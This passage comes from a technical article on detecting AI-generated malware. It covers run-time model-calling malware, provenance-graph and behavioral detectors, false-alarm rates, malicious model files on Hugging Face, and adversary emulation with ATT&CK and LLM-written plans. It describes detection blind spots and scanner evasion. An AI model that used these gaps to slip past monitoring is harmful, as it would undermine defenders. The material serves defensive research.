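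The intrusion also shows how much the result depends on logging. Huntress rebuilt the whole script from Windows' PowerShell logs, which record the text of scripts as they run. Generated code that is never saved as a file can still appear in these logs, where an analyst can read it and match parts of it. The compiled C# code that HONESTCUE runs in memory would not appear in them.

The rest of the attack was conventional. PROMPTSTEAL's prompts specify a subfolder of C:\ProgramData for stolen documents, and Huntress calls C:\ProgramData a common place to store tools. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, techniques for compromising a system stay the same because they depend on the system's technology, not the attacker's. For example, a model can write a new script to list a Windows network's users, but the script still has to get the list from Windows.

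### How much of it reaches victims

Repositories contain a great deal of malware that nobody used in an attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 of 405 files connected to AI in some way, or 3%, appeared in records from customers' computers.

Unit 42 divides the rest into three groups. The largest was demonstration code, including ransomware that demanded payment to an address nobody could withdraw money from. Another was known samples that companies had uploaded again to test their own defenses. The third was ordinary malware that used an AI product's name. Arctic Wolf searched the same kind of repositories and could link only 1.4% of the files it collected to known groups.

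The 12 files came from five families, and Unit 42's products raised an alert for all of them. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how attackers write code but not how the code executes, so existing detection is enough. The evidence supports this for malware written with AI beforehand, but it doesn't cover code generated at run time, because Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five families as calling a model while running.

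The customer records also stop in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and the field has changed a great deal since. In November 2026, Google reported on an AI framework that exploited flaws without any human input, although software makers had already released fixes for them, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

Another weakness is that Unit 42 searched for the 405 files by hash, which misses the customer's copy if a program changes with every victim. The 3% is therefore the share of those exact files that turned up, and a poor estimate of how often their malware families did. The search would most undercount malware that rewrites itself.

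One of the 12, an installer for a fake recipe application, shows that behavior and artifacts are hard to separate even in a product's own alerts. It was signed with a real certificate and reached more than 50 organizations. Unit 42 credits "behavioral analytics" with catching it, noting that few programs at those organizations had the same signer and that the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. An analyst can check both of these file properties without running the program. The decisive verdict came later, after a sandbox had run it.

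All these companies sell detection, so they have a reason to report both that the threat is growing and that their products stop it. Unit 42's low count makes the threat look smaller, but its claim that Palo Alto Networks blocked every sample deserves outside testing. Arctic Wolf also tested its own products on a subset of its files and reports that one of them blocked the majority before they ran, but it gives no exact rate or false-alarm figures.

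### Indicators were already short-lived

Most malware hashes were short-lived long before language models could write malware. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2015 estimated that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to a single organization. The 2016 edition reported that 99% of the malware hashes in one large dataset were in circulation for 58 seconds or less, and that most appeared only once. A file that appears once has almost no measurable lifetime, so the 58-second figure mainly reflects how many files attackers used a single time. Attackers could produce such single-use files by automatically repackaging the same program for each victim, with no new code inside.

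Neither Unit 42 nor Arctic Wolf measured how long AI-written files stay in use, but Unit 42's 12 files give some idea of the range. Unit 42's list of hashes includes eight files of the ransomware FunkSec, which several researchers believe was written partly with AI. FunkSec's developers compiled seven versions in six days, but the recipe installer kept one hash across all the organizations it reached. A search by hash tends to find files like the installer, because they stay the same long enough to turn up in two places.

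These examples don't suggest that generated code has made hashes much less useful than they were in 2016. The larger change may be in how well defenders can recognize tools. A scanner can still recognize a repackaged tool once it is unpacked, but a script that a model writes from scratch may share nothing with the tool it replaces. In the June 2026 intrusion, the generated script did the same job as SharpHound, a network-mapping program that security products recognize immediately. But the attacker also brought SharpShares, another tool that defenders know.

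## Experiments on detecting attacks by behavior

Security companies report that their products catch most of the AI-written malware they find, but they rarely publish the number of false alarms. Academic researchers usually publish their detectors, test data and error counts, so other teams can repeat the tests. Several teams did so in 2025 and 2026. They found good evidence that behavior stays the same when code changes, but much weaker evidence that detectors can tell malicious behavior from ordinary behavior on a real computer.

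### From system calls to a graph

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network directly. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each request is a system call. A monitor that logs system calls therefore captures a program's behavior. For version A of the archive script, a simplified log might look like this:

| Time | Process | Operation | Object |
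|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | command shell | start | script |
| 09:14:02 | script | read | budget.xlsx |
| 09:14:03 | script | write | docs.zip |
| 09:14:05 | script | connect | outside server |
| 09:14:05 | script | send | outside server |

Raw logs are harder to read. A read call, for example, refers to an open file by a number, so the monitor has to keep track of which file the number stands for.

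The "start" records form a process tree, which shows which program launched which. A provenance graph adds files and network connections. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) defines provenance as information about how a digital object came to be in its current state. Each process, file and connection is a node, and each interaction is an arrow in the direction information flowed. Here the arrows run from budget.xlsx to the script, and from the script to both docs.zip and the server. An analyst can follow them backward from the server to find out which documents left the company.

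Versions B and C would produce almost the same graph, but the graph also depends on choices its builder makes. If a program runs a hundred times, the graph can contain one node for it or a hundred. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, measured the effect of such choices in a test of five detectors. One graph had 4,463 nodes when they identified network connections by address alone and 24,623 when they also used the port number. They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious item a higher score than a random harmless one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The AUC of one detector, Magic, ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 depending on how they identified nodes.

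Long-running programs cause another problem. A browser that stays open for weeks touches thousands of files and connections, so the graph links nearly everything to everything else through it.

### Matching a known attack

Analysts can search a provenance graph for a previously described attack. *Poirot* (Milajerdi and Gjomemo, 2019) turns a published threat report into a small graph and looks for a similar pattern in the large graph of a computer's activity.

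Their example is a report on malware called DeputyDog. According to the report, the program writes a file to a shared data folder, adds an entry to the Windows registry so that it survives a restart, and connects to an address in South Korea. The query graph has five nodes: the program file, the running process, the dropped file, the registry entry and the outside address. It leaves out most of the specific names, so the process can have any name, the dropped file can be any file in the application data folder, and the address can be any external one. The hash in the report isn't needed.

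Poirot then lists the candidates for each node in the query and works outward from the node with the fewest, because a common program such as Firefox may appear thousands of times. One arrow in the query may match a longer path in the real graph, since a browser might start several other processes before one of them writes the file. Poirot gives more weight to connections that would be hard for an attacker to fake. It scores the match from 0 to 1 and raises an alert if the score reaches one third.

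Milajerdi and Gjomemo first tested Poirot on ten attacks that a red team made on a simulated company network in a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Poirot found all ten, with scores between 0.45 and 1 at the first alert. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers built the queries from the same descriptions the red team had used.

The second test is more relevant to changing code. Milajerdi and Gjomemo ran one sample from each of seven real malware families and compared Poirot with three tools that search for known hashes, file names and similar indicators. Four of the samples differed from those the threat report had analyzed, or came from a large set that the report only summarized. Poirot detected all seven samples, with scores from 0.62 to 1. The other tools matched known indicators for four samples. For the remaining three, the names and hashes had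 changed or the malware used legitimate names, and the tools produced only generic warnings or none.

The indicator tools did well on DeputyDog, which drops files with unusual names. Milajerdi and Gjomemo acknowledge that such tools may outperform Poirot when malware keeps distinctive artifacts, because the DeputyDog query was small and Poirot couldn't connect the registry entry to the rest.

*HOLMES* (2018) describes a system that needs less detail about a particular attack. It looks for techniques from different stages of an intrusion and links them into one summary graph while the attack is under way. In tests on nine threats modeled on real ones, it detected the campaigns with few false alarms. Both systems still need someone to describe the behavior in advance, as a report or a set of techniques.

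### Model files that run code

The most detailed recent test of pattern matching concerns machine-learning models downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face. Some file formats allow code to run when a model is loaded, so an attacker can hide malware in the file. Most scanners search the file for forbidden functions. An attacker can evade them by using a different function that does the same job, much as rewritten code evades a signature.

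Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a scanner called ModelShield that loads and runs each model and records its system calls. Loading one model can cause thousands of calls unrelated to the attacker, because the software that reads the model also sets up the graphics hardware and loads libraries. ModelShield tags each call with the operation that triggered it and passes the tag to any new threads or processes.

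It then compares the calls with 195 patterns, each a sequence of steps. The patterns fall into eight classes: theft of sensitive information, backdoors, system manipulation, malicious code execution, cryptocurrency mining, remote control, ransomware and privilege escalation. Theft accounts for 83 of the patterns and mining for seven.

ModelShield counts events as a match only if they are linked as well as in the right order. The file that the model opened must be the one it read, the connection it opened must be the one it sent data through, and the amount sent must roughly fit the amount read. These checks are needed because a harmless model that reads a system file to look up an address and then connects to the internet to download its weights can resemble one that is stealing the file.

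Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 29 variants that other researchers had designed to get past scanners by changing the forbidden function, the file format or the way the model loaded. ModelShield detected all 29, while none of the four static scanners caught them all. This is strong evidence that behavior stays recognizable when an attacker changes how malware is delivered. But 25 of the variants contained the same action, reading a private key, so the test doesn't show what happens when a language model also changes what the malware does.

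On an independent set of 336 files, ModelShield raised no false alarms for the 252 harmless ones but detected only 47 of the 84 labeled malicious. Ali and Case went through the 37 misses:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| Ran, but did nothing harmful (for example, only printed text) | 23 |
| Needed missing software or a different operating system | 9 |
| Contained errors or needed a missing file | 4 |
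| Wrongly labeled as malicious | 1 |

Ali and Case don't count any of these as classification errors. That is reasonable for the 23 files that did nothing harmful, but less so for the nine that needed a different environment. A behavioral scanner can only classify what happens on the machine where it runs, and those nine might work on a victim's computer. Five of them worked once the researchers installed the missing packages, and ModelShield then detected all five.

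Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 public models uploaded between March and May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One opened a remote connection for an attacker and had been downloaded 108 times in three days. The static scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41. ModelShield's rate was necessarily 100%, because the set contained only models it had flagged. The comparison is fairer on a subset of 10,000 models, where the researchers ran every static scanner and checked the alerts by hand. The scanners found eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had detected five. Two of the three it missed crashed before their code could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it, and ModelShield's patterns require a harmful follow-up.

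A list of patterns also misses behavior that nobody has thought of. To find gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an unexpected command, which became the 195th pattern, but it also confidently labeled at least one harmless model malicious.

*CogniCrypt* (Edward and Eslamimehr, 2026) tested detection on 2,500 malware samples written by language models. The system runs a program with real inputs and records the condition at each branch, then calculates which inputs would lead down the other branch. A language model chooses which branches to explore first, and a classifier classifies each path by features such as its library calls and memory use. The system classified 97.5% of the AI-written samples correctly, compared with 98.7% of conventional malware.

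The four rival methods scored 8.4 to 52.2 percentage points lower on the AI-written samples. All four examine a file without running it, so the comparison supports studying what a program can do rather than its text, but it doesn't show whether behavior recorded on a live machine would have worked as well. Edward and Eslamimehr also claim provable guarantees, but these assume that the classifier is right, and a user would mainly want to know whether it is.

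### Flagging departures from normal

Anomaly detection learns what normally happens on a computer and raises an alert when something differs enough, so it doesn't need a description of the attack. This makes it attractive for detecting attacks that use generated code, because a new attack doesn't have to resemble an old one to be caught. UNICORN detects anomalies using compact summaries of a long-running provenance graph. Kairos trains a neural network on a provenance graph as it changes over time and gives each event an anomaly score.

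Velox, a simpler detector, converts the text that describes the two sides of each interaction (file paths, command lines or network addresses) to numbers. A small neural network then predicts which type of system call connects them. For example, if a word processor normally reads files in the documents folder, the network learns to predict a read. A poor prediction gives the interaction a high anomaly score. Velox raises an alert if the score exceeds the highest one it gave during a separate period of harmless activity.

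In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in a common framework and found nine shortcomings that hindered practical use. Some detectors had used test data during training, many gave very different results when retrained with the same settings, and researchers had seldom compared them with simple methods. The team's own simple method, Velox, matched or beat the eight detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets.

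Part of the problem was how earlier researchers had counted successes. Some labeled everything within two steps of an attack as malicious, and others labeled whole batches of events. The team checked the data by hand and found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier studies had counted thousands. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, say they did not expect the text alone to work so well, and ask whether the DARPA data is realistic, since its harmless activity is partly synthetic and its attacks are conspicuous.

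Velox's success also complicates the distinction between artifacts and behavior. File paths, command lines and network addresses are artifacts, so a detector that learns which names usually go with which actions may still rely mostly on artifacts.

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) listed every program name and path that appeared during training, then flagged any process whose name or path was not on the list. They compared this method with three published detectors and one of their own, Theseus, on four DARPA datasets. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the malicious processes and most of its alerts are correct.

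| Dataset | List of known names | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The list scored highest on all four datasets, but every score was low. On FiveDirections, only about three in 1,000 of its alerts were correct. The trained detectors did badly partly because their thresholds were very strict. With a lower threshold, Theseus scored 0.623 on Theia, more than twice the list's score, but the researchers found that threshold by trying several on the test data, while a defender has to choose one before the attack.

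Better logs probably help as well. Theia has nearly all the descriptive fields for its processes, and it was the only dataset on which Theseus clearly beat the other trained detectors. In FiveDirections, only 3.1% of processes have a recorded command line. Cadets has just 130 different commands across nearly 225,000 processes, so a detector has little variety to learn from.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines how published scores were calculated. Precision is normally the share of alerts that are correct. A detector called ThreaTrace had a precision of 0.938 on one dataset, but only seven of its 994 alerts were on nodes labeled as malicious. The scoring method gave credit for malicious nodes within two steps of an alert and ignored false alarms within two steps of a malicious node. The score was therefore based on 12,847 successes out of 13,690, not on the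 number of alerts.

They also found that the code for several detectors used the test attacks to choose which saved version of the model to report. Without this selection, Velox's average attack detection precision on Theia fell from 0.755 to 0.423. This score is 1 if a detector finds every attack without false alarms. The average for Orthrus, a more complex detector, fell from 0.526 to 0.280 on Cadets. The ranking of the two detectors on each dataset stayed the same.

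Velox also had a programming error. It was supposed to use only the text of each node, but under some conditions the code multiplied a node's values by $1 + 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of incoming interactions in the current batch. That gave the network some information about the graph's shape. Correcting the error lowered the average score on Cadets and had no clear effect on Theia. A corrected version that encodes file paths differently still scored a perfect 1.00 on Cadets, so text can be enough on some data, though not necessarily on other computers.

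### The same detector on another machine

Xiao and colleagues had access to data from customers of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, covering about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux cloud servers. They tested five published detectors, whose average AUC was 0.87 on a clean Windows test machine with training data from the same machine. The average fell to 0.60 when they trained the detectors on a real user's Windows computer and tested them on the same attack. The real user downloaded files and opened network connections, as the attacker did, so the attack stood out less.

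Training on Linux and testing on Windows lowered the average AUC to 0.49, no better than guessing. Training on Windows and testing on Linux raised it from 0.51 to 0.64, mainly because the detectors had done badly on Linux to begin with. A detector can therefore stop being useful on another machine even though the attack hasn't changed.

A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly. Orthrus had the highest AUC on the Windows test machine, 0.97, but at its normal threshold it found one of the 44 malicious nodes.

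The researchers then tested the detectors on two real attacks. The first had installed cryptocurrency miners on more than 2,000 cloud servers. Four of the five detectors had an AUC below 0.65. NodLink reached 0.92 because the attackers had encoded their commands in a way that made the command lines look very unusual, so its result again depended mostly on text. It found 86% of the malicious processes but also flagged almost 40,000 harmless ones.

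In the second attack, the intruder was already stealing information before recording began, so the supposedly normal training data included the attack. NodLink still reached an AUC of 0.94, since the malicious activity was rare even in the training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on data from the clean test machine instead, its AUC fell to 0.55 and it flagged 75% of the harmless processes. With the same change, Orthrus's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but it found none of the malicious nodes either way.

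Normal behavior also varies a great deal. In more than 96% of the processes in one DARPA collection, under 20% of the records were unlike anything in the training data. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and in about 20% of processes every record was unfamiliar. The researchers trained the five detectors on one day of activity from a computer whose use changed daily, then ran them for the following week, when there was no attack. Three of the five flagged more than 23% of what they examined.

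Some of those false alarms came from new events, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Others came from new file names or addresses in otherwise familiar activity. For two of the detectors, about half of the false alarms came from rare events that had already appeared in the training data, including a Windows service that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information.

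In AI-generated attacks, the harmless activity around the attack differs between companies, and an AI agent may also choose different steps on each machine. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues measure only the effect of differences in harmless activity.

### Why legitimate tools blur the line

Attackers often use programs that are already on the victim's machine or that administrators also use, which is called living off the land. In the June 2026 intrusion that Huntress investigated, the attacker used PowerShell and an ordinary file-copying program. PROMPTSTEAL's model returned standard Windows commands. A defender can't distinguish such activity from an administrator's work by the program name or a single system call.

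A list of known program names is especially weak here because it would flag PROMPTSTEAL's own program the first time it ran on a machine, but not the standard Windows programs that carried out the model's commands. Guerra and colleagues say this kind of attack can evade their list, which they built to test other detectors rather than for protection.

Matching single actions has the opposite problem of flagging too much. Ali and Case cite an earlier study that monitored models for suspicious system calls, such as opening a connection or starting a program, without checking how the calls were related. Of the models it flagged, 84% were false positives. Reading a file with details of the processor, for example, can be part of reconnaissance or an ordinary hardware check.

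Relationships between events help distinguish an attack from normal activity that involves the same names. When Milajerdi and Gjomemo prepared indicators for the three conventional tools, they had to remove every name that also appeared on a clean computer. For one malware family, HawkEye, that left three indicators. Poirot could keep legitimate names in its queries because it matched their connections to other parts of the attack. One query included a malicious process with the same name as a standard Windows process.

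But relationships can be ordinary too, as in the nightly backup. Attackers can also deliberately imitate normal activity, which makes all of these methods less reliable.

### Ten thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector flags 99% of malicious events and only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9.9 malicious events and about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

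$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes more than 830 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. This is the base-rate problem, in which attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless events produces far more false alerts than real ones.

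Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds only one real alert every ten days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million. The static scanners in Ali and Case's subset of 10,000 models had the same problem on a smaller scale. Together they flagged 565 models, of which 557 were harmless.

Combining events can change this a great deal. Suppose the 10 million events form 100,000 chains of 100 events each, where a chain is a program together with everything it started. All 10 malicious events are in one chain. The company now alerts only if a chain contains several flagged events. If false alarms occur independently of one another, the expected numbers are:

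| Flagged events needed in a chain | Harmless chains flagged per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,521 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.4 |

The detector catches each of the malicious chain's ten events 99% of the time, so the chain would almost certainly reach four flagged events. With the same detector, the company would get one real alert, plus a false one about every three days.

Real false alarms are not independent, though, because something that looks odd once tends to look odd every time it happens. In the mining attack that Xiao and colleagues studied, NodLink's 39,817 false alarms came from only 321 distinct programs or other items. A harmless chain with one false alarm will therefore often have many, so requiring four flagged events would remove far fewer chains than the table suggests.

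The same clustering makes false alarms easier to dismiss in groups. Xiao and colleagues grouped processes with similar activity and treated groups that appeared often as probably harmless. This reduced NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to 10% on the computer with changing activity. An analyst who checked one process per group had about a third as much work. However, a widespread attack may also look harmless because it forms a large group.

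Combining events also requires logs that keep the links between them. Milajerdi and Gjomemo point out that attackers may spread their steps over weeks or months, so a company that keeps its logs for only a few days would lose the early steps.

Another approach, used by Velox and several other detectors, is to set the alert threshold at the highest score from a harmless validation period. Moon and colleagues calculated that if future harmless activity resembles the past and the validation period contained $N$ items, each new harmless item has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of exceeding the threshold. With 10 million items in validation and 10 million a day afterward, the company should expect about one false alarm a day. When the researchers reduced the validation set for a Velox or Orthrus model trained on Cadets, without changing the model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to as many as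 464. The assumption that future activity resembles the past did not hold for the real computers that Xiao and colleagues monitored.

Companies that can't check every alert have to cap the number they review, which can hide an attack. Moon and colleagues replayed recorded activity in two-hour blocks with a cap of ten alerts. In one dataset, four of the five trained models flagged both nodes that belonged to the attack, but earlier alerts had already filled the queue, so an analyst would have seen neither. Raising the cap let both into the queue. In another dataset, a cap of ten was enough to catch both attacks, but a cap of five was too low to catch either.

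## Adversary emulation exercises and what they test

Xiao and colleagues found that a detector can work well on one computer and fail on another, so a company can learn little about its own defenses from published scores and has to test its own products, logs and analysts. In adversary emulation, a team repeats a real attacker's documented actions on the company's network, with permission, and then checks what the defenders noticed.

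Strom and colleagues define adversary emulation as applying intelligence about specific adversaries, so the team does what a particular group has done. A red team also thinks like an attacker but doesn't follow known intelligence. It picks a goal, such as the payroll database, and tries to reach it undetected. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two red team exercises by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The teams reached domain-level compromise at both organizations, meaning control of the system that manages a Windows network's accounts and computers. One organization detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other detected nothing.

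A result like that shows that somebody can get in and by which route. It gives little information about techniques the team didn't need, whereas an emulation exercise scores the defenders on every technique in its plan.

### From a threat report to a score

Suppose a threat report describes a group that logs in with a stolen password, looks up the network settings, packs documents into an archive and sends the archive to its own server. The exercise team matches each action to an ATT&CK technique. It then writes a plan that suits the company's network, using a test account, dummy documents and a server the team controls. It carries out the plan, notes the time of every action, and compares its notes with the defenders' records.

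| What the team does | Did the defenders log it? | Did they get an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with the test account | yes | no |
| Looks up the network settings with ipconfig | yes | no |
| Packs the dummy documents | yes | yes |
| Sends the archive to its server | no | no |

The company's coverage is 75% if it counts logged actions and 25% if it counts alerts. Strom and colleagues leave that choice to each organization. They don't recommend an alert for every action. Staff often run ipconfig to fix network problems, for example, so a log that an analyst can consult later may be enough. The last row is the worst result, because no rule can detect an action that the company doesn't record.

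### ATT&CK began as a way to score exercises

MITRE built ATT&CK for exercises in its Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), which began in 2010 and let researchers use a working part of MITRE's own network as a "living lab". Strom and colleagues describe periodic games there that started from the assumption that an intruder was already inside. One team emulated known attackers while another hunted for them in the logs. The main measure of success was how well the hunters detected documented adversary behavior.

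The emulating team also used ATT&CK to write its scenarios. The first model, from September 2013, mainly covered Windows. When MITRE released ATT&CK publicly in May 2015, it had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

ATT&CK's techniques come largely from reported incidents, so a team can repeat them and a defender can look for them. A list used for scoring is easily mistaken for a checklist, but Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK isn't one. It contains only known behavior, and a single entry can stand for many different actions.

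### One technique, ten procedures

In MITRE's example, a rule that watches for ipconfig.exe misses an attacker who gets the same network settings from the PowerShell command Get-NetIPConfiguration, which is a different procedure for the same technique.

MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of System Network Configuration Discovery* (2025) recommends a much broader rule that covers ipconfig, two other built-in programs, and queries through PowerShell or Windows' management interface. To limit false alarms, defenders can also consider which program started the command, which user ran it, and whether several such commands came close together. But the rule is still a list of known methods. A compiled program can request the settings from Windows directly, without starting another program or using PowerShell, and a model can write such a program on request.

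Coverage figures can hide this problem. Suppose a technique has ten procedures, and an exercise tests one, which the company's rule detects. The dashboard then shows the technique as covered, although the exercise has demonstrated detection of only 10% of its procedures. If the rule would also have detected two of the nine untested procedures, the real coverage is 30%.

Suppose the dashboard has 20 techniques with ten procedures each. The exercise tests one procedure per technique, and the company detects 18 of the 20 tested. For each of those 18 techniques, the company's rule detects three of the ten procedures. The company detects nothing for the other two techniques.

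| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Techniques marked as covered | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Procedures the exercise showed it can detect | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Procedures it can really detect | 54 of 200 (27%) |

The 27% may be too pessimistic, because attackers don't use all procedures equally often. If most use the one the exercise tested, the rule will catch most attacks. Attackers also take many steps, and the defender may need to notice only one. If the defender has an independent 30% chance of detecting each of eight steps, an attacker gets through unnoticed only about 6% of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.058$). The chances may not be independent, though, because an attacker whose model writes every tool from scratch may avoid all eight rules for the same reason.

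Testing several procedures, chosen at random, would expose the gap cheaply. A rule that detects three of ten procedures passes a single random test 30% of the time. It passes three different ones with a probability of only

$$\frac{3}{10} \times \frac{2}{9} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{120}$$

Exercise planners rarely choose procedures at random. They have often read the same threat report as the person who wrote the detection rule, so the test uses exactly the procedure that the rule's author had in mind.

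Summiting the Pyramid, a method from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, scores detection rules rather than techniques. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the method measures robustness, or how hard a detection is for an attacker to evade. It builds on Bianco's pyramid and has five levels. The lowest covers values that an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as a hash. The next three cover traces of a tool the attacker brings, traces of a tool already on the machine, and features of some ways of performing the technique. The top level covers features common to every way of performing it.

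The rule for ipconfig.exe would score in the middle, since it depends on a tool that Windows includes but an attacker can do without. A dashboard with this score would show that the technique is only weakly covered. The score comes from analyzing the rule, so the company can find the weakness before any exercise if its analysts know what other procedures exist. A robust rule can still raise many false alarms. The center has made the meaning of "coverage" one of its research questions for 2026, including which logs and context a defender needs to claim it.

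### Atomic Red Team and Caldera

Many companies run their tests with free tools such as Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that each perform one technique in one way. In *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity*, Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,300 tests for over 300 techniques, or about four tests each. The version of ATT&CK they used has 636 techniques and sub-techniques (more specific forms of a technique), so the library has tests for roughly half. One of the tests in *T1016*, the library's page for discovering network settings, imitates the malware TrickBot by running ipconfig and three other standard Windows commands. Passing that test shows that the company can see those four commands.

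Atomic Red Team has no planner, so the user chooses what to run. Caldera, MITRE's emulation platform, can link actions into a whole attack. Its server sends commands to a small program on the test machine, which runs them and returns the output. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) describes how Caldera's most advanced planner chooses among more than 1,700 actions. The user assigns rewards to certain goals, such as stealing sensitive files, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest reward.

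Repeated automated runs generally produce the same sequence of actions. This helps when comparing two security products, but analysts who have already practiced a scenario can recognize it. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues therefore built a planner called Bounty Hunter that chooses actions partly at random, so it takes different paths to the same goal. Users can make the emulated attacker stealthier or easier to detect, and can repeat a run by reusing its random seed. The planner does not use a language model. It still picks from a library of prepared actions, so a rule that matches one of them will match it whenever the planner uses it.

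### The 2025 ATT&CK Evaluations

The best-known emulation exercises are MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE attacks test networks that security vendors defend with their products. The latest round with published results, from December 2025, had two scenarios, which emulated the hacking group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda, according to SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared*. The Scattered Spider scenario was MITRE's first to include an intrusion into cloud services, and the round was the first to test whether products detect reconnaissance. MITRE also changed the scoring to favor accurate alerts that give analysts useful context, which should discourage vendors from raising an alert for everything.

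Eleven vendors took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 30 participants in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew, and SecurityWeek reports that they cited the resources the evaluation requires.

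The test's difficulty may also have contributed to vendors' withdrawal. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said it tries to make the test harder each year and sometimes doesn't "get the balance quite right". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine adds that MITRE began recording the number of alerts in 2024, and that vendors find it hard to tune their products for this measure. That year, MITRE found that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

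MITRE publishes the results for each product but doesn't rank them. Vendors summarize their own results, often as a single percentage. After the 2024 round, Forrester analyst Allie Mellen advised buyers not to trust claims of 100%. In Mellen's view, a vendor that makes such a claim has probably shown only the flattering parts of its results, used settings that no real customer would, or treated the test as a competition. Even a 100% score reported honestly covers only the steps that MITRE ran.

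In September 2026, the British testing company SE Labs announced PIVOT, a rival test that may give buyers another view. Participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Testers impersonate known groups, follow each attack from start to finish, and record whether a product only detected it or stopped it before serious harm. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, which Poireault expects in January 2027. Palo Alto Networks chose this six-month program after leaving MITRE's, which suggests that the workload was not its only objection to MITRE's program.

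### Replaying fixed tools when the code changes

Emulation teams usually run the tool named in the threat report, or a harmless copy of it, so a security product can pass the test by recognizing the file. If the real attacker has a model write new code for every victim, that file will never appear again, and passing the test is almost no evidence that the product would detect the next attack. Teams can check whether a pass depended on the file by recording which rule raised each alert. If the rule matched a hash or a signature, the team should repeat the step with rewritten code and see whether another rule raises an alert.

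Replay can also make a defense look worse than it is. Defenders can detect PROMPTSTEAL by its embedded prompts or its connection to the service that hosts its model. An exercise that replays only the saved Windows commands leaves out both, so it doesn't measure whether a company would detect either.

A more faithful exercise would keep the original program's structure and let a model answer its prompts again in each run. But two products might then face different commands, and it would be unclear whether one was better or just had an easier test. The organizers could avoid this by generating several versions of the commands in advance and running all of them against every product.

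### Letting a model plan the attack

Models can already write and run emulation plans. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, gave four models 11 incident reports, averaging 41.5 pages, from South Korea's internet security agency. Each model listed the attacker's goals and wrote commands to achieve them, which Caldera ran on a test network of up to three Windows computers. When a command failed, the system classified the error and asked the model to fix it, up to three times.

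Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the best results overall. Its plans averaged 27 steps, of which 70% worked on the first attempt and 84% after repairs. Preparing a plan took a little over three minutes and cost $0.35 in model usage. By comparison, MITRE's public library gained 14 scenarios between 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher success rate, 88%, but its plans were half as long and reproduced less of what the reports described.

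Claude's plans included only 52% of the techniques in the reports. Choi and colleagues examined one report closely and found 19 techniques in both the report and the plan, 35 only in the report and two only in the plan. Some of the 35 appeared in the plan under another label. For example, the plan created and started a Windows service in one step, which the report listed as two techniques. Others were absent from the plan, including a web shell, a script that lets an attacker control a web server. A company that passed this exercise might wrongly conclude that it had been tested against the whole attack.

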